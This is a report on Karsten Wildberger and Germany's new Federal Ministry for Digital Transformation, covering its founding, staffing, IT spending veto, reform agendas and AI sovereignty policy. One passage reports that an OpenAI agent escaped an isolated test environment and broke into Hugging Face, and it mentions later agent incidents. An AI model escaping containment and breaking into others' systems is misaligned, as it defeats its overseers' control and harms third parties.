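# Karsten Wildberger and Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS), 2025–2026

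## Wildberger and the founding of the ministry

Karsten Wildberger (born 1969) is a German manager and politician. Since 6 May 2025 he has headed the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, BMDS), Germany's first separate digital ministry. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU) created it on his first day in office. He governs in coalition with the CDU's Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and the Social Democrats (SPD). The ministry is responsible for digital policy, which covers networks, data, the digital economy and the implementation of EU digital law in Germany, including the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. It is also responsible for the federal administration's IT, online public services and cutting red tape.

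### Career before 2025

Wildberger came to the post from business. He studied physics in Munich and Aachen and finished a doctorate at Aachen and the Jülich Research Centre in 1997, according to the federal government's short biography, *Karsten Wildberger is Federal Minister*. He then spent five years as a consultant at Boston Consulting Group, during which he earned an MBA from the business school INSEAD. He next moved into telecommunications, first at Deutsche Telekom and from 2006 on the boards of Vodafone in Romania and the UK. The ministry's CV, *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, then lists him as a non-executive director of the Australian operator Telstra (2012 to 2016) and a member of the management board of the energy company E.ON (2016 to 2021). From 2021 he was chief executive of Ceconomy and of its MediaMarktSaturn group, which runs the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn.

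Wildberger had spent two decades running business operations and had not worked in politics. When Merz nominated him, heise online's *Government formation* described a manager with no experience of Berlin who had made few public political statements. His one visible political tie was to the CDU Economic Council, which brings business views into the party and had counted him as an honorary member since 2017. In April 2025, GamesMarket reported, he asked Ceconomy's supervisory board to release him to join the government. He joined the CDU only in May 2025, the month he took office, and heise online's *Digital Minister wants to make Germany the "driving force of Europe"* still described him as non-party in its report on his first statement as minister. In that statement, he promised "concrete, visible progress in digitalization".

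### Digital policy before the ministry

Before 2025, German governments organised digital policy in several ways without giving it a ministry of its own. Under Angela Merkel, Dorothee Bär was minister of state for digitisation in the Chancellery from 2018 to 2021. The next coalition abolished that post and turned the transport ministry into a ministry for digital affairs and transport. Bitkom (2024), the association of the German digital industry, gave that coalition some credit for this step and for a digital strategy that the whole cabinet supported, but concluded that Germany had tried various set-ups without real success. It called for a "real" digital ministry with broad rights and resources, and advised the next government to create it during the usual post-election reshuffle of responsibilities so that it could start work quickly.

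Divided responsibility also caused problems in Brussels. In a 2025 inquiry in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, the Greens argued that Germany had repeatedly abstained or had no agreed position on important EU digital laws because several ministries had shared the lead on them. The Greens were in opposition by then but had been part of the previous government, so this was partly a criticism of their own time in office.

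Merz had promised a digital ministry in the election campaign, and the CDU, CSU and SPD wrote it into their coalition agreement. The idea was not very controversial, and both industry and the Greens wanted it. But it was still unclear how much the existing ministries would have to hand over.

### What the organisational decree moved

Merz settled this with an organisational decree, an order that lets a chancellor rearrange the ministries without a vote in parliament. The *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, took effect immediately on 6 May 2025. It transferred responsibilities from six parts of the government to the BMDS. The table lists these with the number of posts transferred by May 2026, based on figures the government later gave to parliament.

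| Source | What moved to the BMDS | Posts moved |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellery | Basic questions of digital policy; strategic foresight; behavioural research and citizen-centred policy | 9.6 |
| Interior ministry | Digital administration; steering of federal IT; government networks; general IT procurement; cybersecurity within the federal administration | 289.5 |
| Transport ministry | Digital and data policy; digital infrastructure | 128.6 |
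| Economy ministry | Digital economy; digital sovereignty; law on data use; better regulation; the Digital Summit | 48 |
| Finance ministry | ITZBund, the federal IT service centre, without its tax work; the sovereign cloud | 41 |
| Justice ministry | Lead on implementing the AI Act; the office for cutting red tape and for the National Regulatory Control Council | 29 |

Digital sovereignty is, roughly, the ability of a state or economy to choose, control and replace the technology it depends on. The Digital Summit is the government's annual digital policy conference, and the National Regulatory Control Council is an independent body that checks what draft laws will cost. The justice ministry gave up few posts but one major task, leading the work to set up the national authorities needed to enforce the AI Act. The transport ministry lost all its digital responsibilities. Outgoing minister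 Volker Wissing handed over to two successors, Patrick Schnieder for transport and Wildberger for digital affairs, according to the transport ministry's notice of the handover (BMV, 2025).

Merz also gave the BMDS a new power, not transferred from any other ministry, to approve or refuse major IT spending by most of the federal administration. A general clause in the decree extends every transfer to the European and international side of the subject. This is directly relevant to the Greens' complaint about abstentions, because it lets the minister who leads on a subject in Berlin also lead on it in Brussels.

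Of the 545.7 posts transferred to the BMDS, 53 per cent came from the interior ministry and 24 per cent from the transport ministry. The economy ministry, which gave up the digital economy and digital sovereignty, supplied 9 per cent, so a minister who wanted to concentrate on industrial policy would have had few people to work on it. Posts are a crude measure of importance, but by staff the BMDS began largely as the interior ministry's digital administration branch, with the transport ministry's infrastructure and data teams attached.

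### What stayed with other ministries

Much of AI policy went to the research ministry, which Dorothee Bär now heads. The same decree transferred the government's high-tech agenda, the federal innovation agency SPRIND and the "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, there from the economy ministry. It also gave Bär's ministry responsibility for the development of digital technologies. Merz was reassigning these responsibilities anyway and could have given them to Wildberger. As a result, Wildberger leads on applying AI law in Germany and on AI in the federal administration, while Bär has the main programmes for developing the technology and building computing capacity.

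The division of responsibilities between the BMDS and the interior ministry is harder to define. Responsibility for cybersecurity within the federal administration moved to the BMDS, but the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, is not among the transfers and so stayed with the interior ministry. The BMDS (2026) organisational chart of 1 May 2026 nevertheless includes the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, as the federal government's chief information security officer.

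Responsibility for data protection is also split between the interior ministry and the BMDS. General data protection law does not appear in the decree's list, and the interior ministry expressly kept its own data policy. But the BMDS leads on the German law on data protection in telecommunications and digital services, which includes the rules on cookies, and on the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications.

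Identity management is perhaps the most awkward exception. The decree leaves it with the interior ministry, along with passports and identity cards, although nearly every online public service has to verify who is requesting it. Bitkom welcomed most of the decree but called identity a core subject of digitalisation and wanted the new ministry to have at least an advisory role. The problem is practical. The internet industry association eco (2026) put the European digital identity wallet, an app for official proofs of identity, first on its list of projects it wanted the BMDS to deliver.

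Only part of ITZBund moved to the BMDS. The constitution assigns certain tax tasks to the federal finance authorities, so the finance ministry kept those tasks and had to found a new IT provider for them.

### Building up the ministry

The decree gave the ministries until 1 August 2025 to settle the details of the handover and report them to the Chancellery. In a budget speech published by the Bundesregierung, Wildberger called the founding of a ministry a feat of strength and admitted that some things were still missing. He also praised his staff's courage to improvise, which they needed for some time.

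The best account of the ministry's build-up is *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), Bundestag paper 21/5842. It contains 27 questions from the Greens and the government's answers, which the BMDS sent on 6 May 2026, the first anniversary of its founding. By then, all the posts due to move to the ministry had been transferred except 14 from the interior ministry, which were to follow in the summer.

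A new ministry also needs staff to manage personnel, budgets and buildings. Merz's decree therefore added a fixed supplement of 10 per cent to the specialist staff transferred to the BMDS. The government's figures show 40.5 of these support posts. If the totals in the table include them, the supplement came to about 8 per cent, and most of the shortfall is from the transport ministry, which sent five support posts and about 124 others. The government's explanation is that each ministry worked out the details with the BMDS in an administrative agreement.

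On 30 April 2026 the BMDS had 109 vacant posts. The service department, which handles personnel and organisation, had the most, with 36. The minister's leadership area had 22, and the department for digital policy and the economy had 13. The shortage in the service department may help to explain why the other gaps took so long to close. The government attributed the vacancies to normal turnover and to the ministry still being set up, and said that many appointments were under way. The share of posts that were vacant is less certain. *Over 100 Vacancies Plague newly Established Digital Ministry* (2026), a report on the minor news site osna.fm, says Wildberger told the Bundestag that the ministry employed 550 people. If that is right, about one post in six was vacant.

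The ministry is responsible for the federal government's IT, but had none of its own in regular operation until the end of March 2026. For almost eleven months, its staff used systems run by other ministries. The BMDS is the first ministry to use ITZBund's standard federal workstation in an environment cleared for restricted documents, and the BSI confirmed that the setup meets the government's baseline security requirements. Wildberger was testing in his own ministry the kind of shared system that the rest of the administration is supposed to adopt. He was also in temporary offices for more than a year, and had only just moved into the ministry's new building in June 2026, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Digitalminister Karsten Wildberger treibt Staatsmodernisierung voran*.

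In the preamble to their questions, the Greens recalled that they had supported a separate digital ministry and said that delay had been the main feature of its first year. They cited the unfinished move, the late IT and the many months of negotiation between ministries over the handover. More broadly, they said that the ministry had failed to become the strategic engine of digital policy and that unclear responsibilities still weakened Germany's voice in Europe. heise online's *Missing Link*, an assessment from the same month, similarly argued that Wildberger was running a "state product agency" and that political design was missing.

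The government replied that such difficulties were to be expected when a ministry starts from nothing, and that it had overcome them thanks to its staff, the other ministries and parliament's budget decisions. That claim was somewhat premature, since 109 posts were still vacant and the ministry still had to move offices. The two sides largely agree on the practical facts but disagree about whether a year is a long time for such a job. It is hard to say what a normal pace would be because Germany has so rarely built a federal ministry from parts of six others. Neither the staffing figures nor the government's short reply can settle the larger charge, which depends on what the ministry did with the staff it had.

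### The state secretaries

German ministries have two posts with nearly the same title. A state secretary is the ministry's most senior civil servant and runs its departments under the minister. A parliamentary state secretary is a politician, normally a member of the Bundestag, who helps the minister with political work. These posts matter more than usual when the minister is new to both parliament and public administration.

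Wildberger began with two state secretaries, Markus Richter and Luise Hölscher, and two parliamentary state secretaries, Thomas Jarzombek and Philipp Amthor, according to the BMDS (2025) chart of August 2025. Jarzombek's responsibilities included the department for digital policy and the economy, and Amthor's included the service department. Richter provided continuity, having moved from the interior ministry along with responsibility for federal IT. According to the BMDS's *Dr. Markus Richter*, he had been a state secretary there and the federal government's commissioner for information technology since 2020, and before that had run IT at the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees.

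Hölscher left between August 2025 and 1 May 2026. The 1 May chart no longer includes her name, and Richter alone is shown over all five departments that the state secretaries had overseen. The ministry did not replace her. By August 2026, its web page *Leadership* mentioned a single state secretary with civil servant status, though the next paragraph still referred to the minister and his state secretaries as "the three of them".

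After Jens Spahn resigned as leader of the CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag in July 2026, Merz reshuffled several posts and moved Amthor to the Chancellery as minister of state for cooperation between the federal government and the states, according to the news.de report *Nach Spahns Rücktritt*. Gitta Connemann took Amthor's place at the BMDS, Krüger (2026) reported on 28 July in *Chaos bei Regierungsumbau*. The BMDS's *Gitta Connemann* dates her new post from July 2026. Connemann, a lawyer and a member of the Bundestag since 2002, had been a parliamentary state secretary at the economy ministry. She remains the government's commissioner for small and medium-sized businesses and chairs the CDU's association for them.

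The internet industry welcomed her but was uneasy about the timing. eco hoped that her business background would tie digital policy more closely to growth and competition, but warned that projects already under way must not start over because of the change of personnel. It added that cutting red tape was necessary but did not amount to a digital policy. Amthor remains close to the ministry's work, because the federal government and the states do much of their joint work on modernising the administration in meetings held by the Chancellery.

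Since the reshuffle, Richter has been the only civil-service state secretary, and Jarzombek and Connemann are the parliamentary state secretaries. After Wildberger had worked on modernising the state for more than a year, the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Staatsmodernisierung* said that people could notice the modernisation but could also miss it.

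## How the ministry steers federal IT and administrative reform

Wildberger has two main ways to change how other ministries work. He can refuse their IT spending, a power that only the BMDS holds. He can also hold them to a reform programme that the whole cabinet has adopted, but this depends on other ministries, and often the states, doing what they have promised.

### The IT spending veto

The veto covers the Chancellery, the federal ministries and the agencies directly under them. The defence ministry and its agencies, the security authorities (including the foreign intelligence service) and the tax administration under the finance ministry are exempt. The veto also doesn't cover legally independent federal bodies, such as the Federal Employment Agency. The Greens asked whether the government would extend it to these bodies. In its May 2026 answer, which the Bundestag published, the government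 replied only that the BMDS was applying the decree as written.

Within this area, a ministry needs the BMDS's approval for planned IT spending that meets any one of these conditions:

- It costs at least €500,000 a year.
- It costs at least €3 million over the life of the project.
- It serves a strategic purpose, whatever it costs. Examples are federal IT infrastructure, cybersecurity, applications that several ministries share, and IT projects promised in the coalition agreement.

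The definition of IT spending is broad and includes training and outside consultants as well as hardware, software and day-to-day operation.

An agency planning a new case-management system for €400,000 a year over eight years would have to submit the project because the total is €3.2 million, even though the annual cost is below the first threshold. Over six years, the total would be €2.4 million, and the project would need review only if it counted as strategic. An agency could therefore try to avoid BMDS review by planning for shorter periods, although the strategic condition is broad enough to cover many such projects.

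The review follows the budget calendar. Each year the finance ministry sends the other ministries a circular on how to draw up their budget requests, which now includes the rules for the veto and the BMDS's priorities. The priorities for the 2027 budget include AI, cloud services, data centres, government networks and overlaps with the shared federal IT. The BMDS then checks the ministries' overall IT plans and individual projects against its own criteria. It can approve a project, attach comments or conditions, or refuse it. The government says the BMDS relies mainly on dialogue.

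By the end of March 2026, the BMDS had examined more than 200 projects from all ministries. It made comments or set conditions in over 50 cases, about a quarter, and refused a few projects. In April, as ministries prepared their 2027 budgets, the number of projects awaiting review rose tenfold. The government provisionally considers the veto effective and plans an evaluation in 2028, the last full year before the next regular election.

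The BMDS uses its review power, so other ministries cannot treat the review as a formality. It is unknown whether the review has saved any money, because the government gave no sums and did not name the refused projects. The government also counted comments and conditions together, so advice counts the same as an order to redesign a system. The figures could also understate the review's effect, since a ministry may drop a weak plan before the BMDS sees it. A proper test would compare planned costs before and after review and check whether the approved systems arrived on time and worked.

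The rise in April makes the quality of the reviews harder to judge. If the 200 earlier projects are the baseline, the BMDS had to examine about 2,000 projects in one budget round while many of its posts were vacant. It may have had to approve most of them without close review.

The BMDS was less forthcoming about its own spending. The Greens asked for a list of its contracts with consultants, agencies and other outside providers, including the purpose and value of each. The government replied that the question was too extensive to answer by the short deadline and that its annual report on consultancy payments takes several months to compile. This explanation is plausible, but other ministries now have to clear their own use of outside support with the BMDS.

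### The modernisation agenda

The cabinet adopted the reform programme, the *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (Bundesregierung, 2025), on 1 October 2025. It contains more than 80 measures in five fields of action. Wildberger's letter to the coalition's members of parliament, *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung* (2025), lists these fields as cutting red tape, better lawmaking, services built around citizens and firms, staff development and an efficient federal administration. The agenda also has 23 "lever projects" meant to bring concrete benefits, including registering a vehicle online and founding a company within 24 hours. Bitkom (2025) welcomed the agenda, and its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, said that Wildberger had delivered it in record time.

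In December 2025, the federal government and the states agreed on a second agenda, with 223 measures. Wildberger needs it because states and municipalities provide most of the services that people use, and his veto does not apply to them. Much of the work on digital services goes through the IT Planning Council, the joint federal-state body for public IT. The council considers about 30 of the measures highly relevant to its own work (IT-Planungsrat, 2026). The coalition has also promised to reform Article 91c of the constitution, which governs IT cooperation between the federal government and the states, but in May 2026 the government was still examining options.

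The main financial target is to cut bureaucracy costs by €16 billion. In a New Year letter to ministry staff (BMDS, 2026), Wildberger repeated that target and put the gross relief from measures the cabinet had already adopted at about €8 billion. The Bundesregierung (2026) estimated in its 15 July report on cutting red tape that the measures launched by then would bring relief of about €9.8 billion a year.

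The target and the July figure measure different things, so the government is not necessarily 60 per cent of the way to its target. The target covers bureaucracy costs, which are what people and firms spend on forms, reports and records for the authorities. The July figure also includes other costs of complying with the law, such as buying equipment that a rule requires. It is an estimate, and it covers measures that the government has "launched" but that may not be in force yet, so a firm may still have the same forms to fill in.

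### The breakthrough projects

Inside the BMDS, Wildberger organises the work around eight "breakthrough projects". Each is closer to a theme than a project and covers one aspect of digitalisation or state modernisation. The ministry assigns every one of its programmes, individual projects and draft laws to one of the eight. A unit that reports directly to Wildberger helps staff set goals and gives the ministry's leadership information for deciding priorities.

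This resembles how a large company manages its projects. Like a company, the ministry tracks progress internally, which makes it difficult for outsiders to follow. When the Greens asked for the BMDS's targets and milestones for 2026 and how it would measure them, the government gave no figures and referred them to the ministry's website, the coalition agreement and the two agendas. That makes it harder to check Wildberger's claim to parliament in October 2025 that the government had stopped talking about modernising the state and was doing it (Bundesregierung, 2025). Some of the ministry's work does have public targets, and the best examples are the identity wallet and AI in the administration.

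In his New Year letter, Wildberger promised to launch the European digital identity wallet in early 2027, for uses including banking, shopping and logging in to websites. The ministry showed Merz the wallet, among other projects, at its anniversary event on 7 May 2026. On the same day, Bitkom (2026) called its swift introduction one of the decisive tests still to come. The launch date is easy to check, but it is a modest target. Wildberger's letter set no goal for how many people should use the wallet or how many services should accept it, and the app would be of little use without both users and participating services.

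The plans for AI are more ambitious but less specific. For 2026, Wildberger promised the "leap" to a service portal with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. He wants to build the portal with the states and municipalities. The main trial is the Agentic AI Hub, which brings technology suppliers and public authorities together to test such systems. The BMDS commissioned DigitalService, the federal government's own digital company, to run the pilots with a budget of at most €500,000 for non-staff costs, including €212,849 for the pilot projects themselves. The total budget does not exceed the annual threshold for the IT spending veto.

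An evaluation of the pilots is to check whether each system works with a municipality's existing IT, gives correct answers and complies with the law. It separately assesses whether the system could work on a larger scale. The BMDS will then choose which AI agents to test more widely. As of May 2026, the ministry was still working on a timetable and had not decided whether the remaining money could pay for continued use. The next step would be a larger pilot, so a nationwide portal for citizens was still some way off.

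Wildberger made a much bigger claim about planning permission in a May 2026 speech, saying that checking applications with AI cuts the effort for complex infrastructure permits by more than 80 per cent (Bundesregierung, 2026). The figure is his own, and its value depends on which part of the procedure it covers. Saving officials time on checking documents would be useful, but applicants may still have to wait for expert reports, objections and court cases. The time from application to decision would be a better measure.

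The BMDS also wants to use AI to cut red tape. The federal government and the states are reviewing every legal duty to report or keep records, and the BMDS plans a central AI tool to help them, according to a June 2026 progress report by the Bundesregierung (2026). A report on which reporting duties they want to keep is due by 31 December 2026.

### The October 2026 progress report

In the summer of 2026, the Greens formally asked the government how far it had carried out the federal modernisation agenda (Heuberger, Dillschneider and colleagues, *Aktueller Umsetzungsstand der Modernisierungsagenda Bund*, 2026). On 7 October 2026, a year after the agenda was adopted, Wildberger presented a progress report to the cabinet. He said much was done and much was still in progress, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Minister Wildberger zieht Zwischenbilanz zu Staatsmodernisierung, Wirtschaft reagiert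 ungeduldig* (2026). He also restated the aim of reducing reporting duties by 30 per cent.

Of the 23 lever projects, five were complete and 18 were under way, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung meldet Fortschritte bei Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The government said it had to do more. The table compares these figures with three earlier counts. One is from BMDS's *Bund und Länder einig über Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), on the agenda with the states. The other two are from Bitkom's *Ein Jahr Digitalministerium* (2026) and the monitor of state modernisation it published in June.

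| Measures | Counted by | Total | Completed | Under way | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital policy plans of all ministries, April 2026 | Industry | 221 | 9% | 53% | 38% |
| Main measures from both agendas, June 2026 | Industry | 222 | 9% | 69% | 22% |
| Short-term measures agreed with the states, June 2026 | Government | 60 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Federal lever projects, October 2026 | Government | 23 | 22% | 78% | 0% |

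The government's figures look better largely because they cover short lists of priority measures, while Bitkom counted the wider programme. The dates differ too, so the two sides do not necessarily disagree. All four counts give the same weight to a minor change to a form as to a new national IT system.

Bitkom has been a fairly friendly critic. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, said in June that the figures showed the government was delivering, although only 9 per cent of the measures were complete. By October the association wanted more speed, according to the headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Bitkom mahnt zu mehr Tempo* (2026). Some of its members sell digital technology to the state, so they know where progress is slow and have a commercial interest in speeding it up. Pressure also came from beyond the digital industry, with several business associations demanding that the reforms reach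 firms quickly, ntv's *Wirtschaftsverbände fordern schnelle Umsetzung von Staatsmodernisierungen* (2026) reported.

Press assessments were mixed. A commentary in the Stuttgarter Zeitung said Wildberger had achieved a fair amount but had even more left to do. The newspaper's review of individual reforms, *Bürokratie* (2026), gave examples of successes, complications and failed projects.

In his speech at the ministry's anniversary, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, Wildberger (2026) said that trust comes from results and not from announcements, which is a stricter standard than the number of completed measures. The evidence is weaker by that standard. *Behörden-Digimeter 2026* (2026), a study by the employer-funded German Economic Institute (IW), used the government's own data on online services and found that the administration was still digitalising only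 very slowly. The law had required 577 important groups of services to be online by the end of 2022. Wildberger inherited that backlog and has had only a year to clear it, but citizens are more likely to notice those services than a completed lever project.

When Wildberger and two state premiers presented a positive interim review of the federal-state agenda in June 2026, the Left party criticised the reforms for curtailing workers' rights (Maier 2026, *Die Staatsmodernisierung zieht sich*, taz). The criticism came four months before the October report, but it applies to any reform judged by how much it lowers costs for firms. For example, recording working hours costs an employer money, but the records can serve as evidence for an employee in a dispute over pay. If the government abolished the duty to keep them, its relief figures would include the employer's saving but not the employee's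 loss.

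## Wildberger's case for building AI and gaining digital sovereignty

Wildberger wants German authorities to use AI, but he also wants Germany to build it. He made the case to the Bundestag in May 2026, saying that Germany had watched for 30 years as others led the shifts to the internet, the cloud and the platform economy, and that the standards, products and leading companies all came from elsewhere. He said AI gives Germany another chance, "perhaps the last", to catch up with the world's best. To build AI, he said, Germany needs its own rules, infrastructure and ecosystem.

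Wildberger's history is broadly right, although it leaves out SAP, the German business software company. His claim that this window may be the last is harder to support. By his own account, three earlier windows opened in 30 years, so one might expect another after AI. AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, because an early leader might then be impossible to catch. Wildberger does not make this argument in the speech.

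### Growth, and what it depends on

Wildberger's growth forecasts are very high. In September he told the weekly Die Zeit that China's economy had grown by more than 5 per cent a year over the past decade and that Germany could manage similar rates if it handled AI well, according to dts (2026), in *KI kann Deutschland zu fünf Prozent Wachstum führen*. By December he thought growth beyond 4 or 5 per cent "totally realistic", as Dernbach (2026) reported for the news agency dpa in *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*.

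An economy growing at 5 per cent a year doubles in about 14 years. Germany last grew that fast around reunification, and its output shrank in both 2023 and 2024. The comparison with China is weak evidence of what AI can do for a rich country with an ageing workforce, because China was catching up. It grew by building infrastructure, moving workers into industry and adopting technology that richer countries already had.

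Wildberger makes this growth conditional on companies and the state using AI far more widely to produce goods and services, and he told dpa that Germany was too slow at this. His growth argument is therefore mainly an argument for adopting AI. A machine-tool maker that designs its products faster with an American model benefits regardless of who built the model. The case for building AI at home has to rest on the profits of AI companies and on control over the technology.

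Wildberger made the argument about control most clearly in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He called this "very alarming" in a Reuters interview carried in Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026). He concluded that AI needs stronger safeguards and that Europe must become self-sufficient faster, because it knows little about what foreign providers' systems can do and could lose access to them at short notice.

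The risk of losing access is a good reason to have a European alternative. The breach is a weaker reason, because a European agent could also escape from a test environment. Building AI in Europe would give European regulators easier access to the developers but would not make the systems safe.

It is also unclear how far Germany is supposed to get in AI. In July, Wildberger wanted European systems that compete at the technological frontier. A month later, *Nummer 3 oder 4 bei KI weltweit gutes Zwischenziel* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported from a retreat in Neuhardenberg that he had called third or fourth place in the world a good interim goal. Germany could come third and still be a long way behind the United States and China. By November, according to the headline of Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026), the goal was an "AI country by 2030", which is even harder to check.

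### First jobs

Wildberger does not expect the gains to reach everyone automatically. He told dpa that getting young people into work was the biggest social challenge of the AI age and a "generational task". Employers in some industries are more reluctant to hire beginners because machines already do certain tasks better. He called for new approaches and "a different contract" to ensure that young people are introduced to work as well as taught.

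Wildberger considers a debate about an unconditional basic income premature. He argues that Germany should first use AI to produce growth and then spend the proceeds on helping people through the change. He takes the same view of an AI tax, which the SPD had proposed. According to *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer* (2026), he said in October that he wanted growth and was not talking about new taxes.

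The problem with this sequence is that, by Wildberger's own description, some employers are already hiring fewer beginners, while the growth that is supposed to pay for help has yet to arrive. Someone who left school in 2026 can't wait for that growth, so training places or subsidies for first jobs would have to start earlier and be funded some other way.

### What has changed since 2025

Wildberger took office as an impatient critic of regulation. Within days he told the CDU Economic Council that data protection must not become a brake on innovation, according to heise's *New Digital Minister*. He has kept that view, warning in the Die Zeit interview against trying to settle everything in long negotiations first, because competitors would not wait.

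After the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, Wildberger also said that the risks of AI were real and called for international oversight modelled on nuclear oversight, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). Later that month he demanded more safety from AI companies, as *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026) reported.

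On 3 September, news agencies reported both Wildberger's warning about long negotiations and his call for a global authority. The two are compatible if he wants light rules for the many companies that use AI and strict oversight of the few that develop the most powerful systems. But creating a global authority would itself require long negotiations. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, even though only a few states had nuclear technology at the time.

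Wildberger criticises Germany's dependence on American technology companies but does not want to shut them out. In an ntv interview, *Ich halte Peter Thiels Ideen für extrem abwegig* (Peters, 2026), he blamed decades of political failure for this dependence and said he was shocked that the country was only now waking up. The title refers to the American investor Peter Thiel, whose ideas he finds extremely misguided. He told dpa in December that sovereignty is a matter of "and", not "either-or", and that Germany should build secure systems in which it controls its own data while also developing European key technologies.

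Wildberger attended the opening of Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026 and a press conference for Google's new AI centre in Berlin in March, according to a list of meetings with technology companies, which the Bundesregierung (2026) gave the Greens in May.

### The Franco-German summit and its task force

The German and French governments held the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, with Merz and President Emmanuel Macron attending. According to the two governments, companies pledged to invest more than €12 billion. SAP and the French AI developer Mistral agreed to work with both governments on AI for public administration. The governments called for simpler EU digital rules and set up a joint task force on European digital sovereignty, due to report in 2026.

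The investment total is a weak measure of success. Companies can pledge money they had already planned to spend, and a large data centre project counts the same whether or not it reduces dependence on foreign chips and software. The task force mattered more for policy because the two governments first had to agree on what they were trying to achieve.

Six months later, there had been little progress. The Greens asked which results of the 2025 summit the BMDS was implementing, how and by when. In its answer, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government named the task force as a main result but gave no timetable. Ministries were still working on a "further developed" definition of digital sovereignty and a description of the goal, which the task force would use in its work. The government called the task force a continuing process and planned to bring in other EU member states.

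Involving more countries makes sense for a European policy, but it makes agreement harder. France and Germany could not simply impose a definition on governments that depend more on American suppliers or have no large technology companies of their own to favour.

The definition was still missing from public debate in November 2026. The motto of that month's Digital Summit promised "secure, sovereign and competitive AI". But according to *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (Menhard, 2026), a critical report for the Catholic news agency KNA, neither Wildberger nor other government representatives explained what sovereign AI meant.

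### Three meanings of sovereignty

People who call for digital sovereignty often want different things. The table sets out three common meanings.

| Meaning | Test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| European ownership | Does a European company own and run the system? | A European supplier can also trap its customers, and a foreign buyer can take it over |
| Open models | Can users run, inspect and change the model without its maker? | The chips, data centres and surrounding software may still come from abroad |
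| Ability to switch | Can users move to another supplier at a bearable cost? | All the alternatives may come from the same country |

What the state should buy depends on which definition of digital sovereignty it uses. A federal agency that runs an American model in a German data centre is dependent by the ownership test. If the agency has its own copy of an open model, it passes the second test, because it can keep using the model even if the developer withdraws from Europe. If the model is closed but the agency's software works equally well with a rival model, the agency passes only the third test.

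Jutta Horstmann, a spokesperson for the Open Source Business Alliance, told Menhard that the most capable models used in Germany come from the United States and that suppliers have built them deep into established applications, platforms and operating systems. In her view, only open-source models and applications give users full control. Her association represents open-source companies, which would benefit from a policy favouring open source. Her point about integration is still strong, because an office that can replace its AI model but not the software around it remains largely dependent on its suppliers.

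Wildberger's "and" combines parts of all three meanings without ranking them. This allows for American cloud services, European models and open software, which is probably realistic because Germany can't replace everything at once. But it gives officials little help in choosing between a European product and a better American one.

The government's main technical answer is the Deutschland-Stack, a shared foundation of standards, cloud infrastructure and a platform for applications. In his May speech, Wildberger named the identity wallet as one of the services to be built on it. Common standards would mainly help an authority replace one component without rebuilding the rest.

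### Computing capacity

Developing and running AI takes large data centres. Wildberger told parliament that the government's strategy would double Germany's data centre capacity by 2030 and quadruple the capacity for AI. Research minister Bär is responsible for the largest public projects, the AI gigafactories.

The government was much less definite when the Greens asked how much computing power Germany would need. It cited a 2025 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that demand for AI computing power could triple from 1.6 gigawatts in 2025 to 4.8 gigawatts in 2030. Another estimate, from a source the government calls KIRA, is 4.2 gigawatts in 2028, when Deloitte's figure would be only about 3.1 gigawatts at a constant growth rate. The government warned that such forecasts are very uncertain and that their assumptions are not disclosed in detail.

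Both estimates are of demand, so whether quadrupling AI capacity would meet a tripling of demand depends on how much capacity Germany starts with. To reach 4.8 gigawatts in 2030, it would have to start with at least 1.2 gigawatts. If it starts with half of that, it will meet only half of the demand even if Wildberger hits his target.

Gigawatts measure electrical power, not computing capacity, so newer chips could do more with the same power. The totals also combine training AI models with running them. Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of computing power in one place, while running finished models can be spread over many data centres. The Greens asked for separate figures for training and use, but the government said the split was hard to estimate. Without it, it is unclear whether the planned data centres would help Germany build its own AI, as Wildberger wants, or mostly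 run models built by others.

The government told the Greens that companies decide whether to build private AI computing capacity and that this was not primarily a matter for the state. Wildberger made a similar point to Reuters. He argued that German energy costs are higher than in some other markets but not prohibitive, and wondered why more European companies were not investing when "good money can still be made". Investors may doubt that European customers will pay for local capacity when American suppliers already offer it.

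### Open source and dependence

The coalition agreement promised "ambitious goals" for open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, use and change. In May 2026 the government still had no figures for these goals. The Greens had asked about open source's share of federal software spending, its use in the administration, and open standards. The government replied that its plans depended partly on a forthcoming European Commission strategy for open digital ecosystems, and it would discuss how to measure progress once that strategy was complete.

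The federal government can decide what software it buys without waiting for the EU, although waiting may avoid conflicting standards. The BMDS could also use its veto over IT spending to make other ministries explain how they would switch suppliers.

The government also doesn't keep a continuous record of what its administration depends on. When asked why, it said existing studies already showed where action was urgent. The interior ministry commissioned a study on individual software suppliers in 2019 and another on database products in 2021, and the BMDS commissioned one on large language models in 2025. Such studies can identify the worst problems, but they can't show whether dependence is rising or falling from year to year, which a minister who promises more sovereignty would need to know.

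### Canada, Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Germany has also looked for partners outside Europe and the United States, and has joined Canada in a Sovereign Technology Alliance. According to Menhard, the main development under the alliance so far is that the Canadian AI company Cohere bought the German AI start-up Aleph Alpha.

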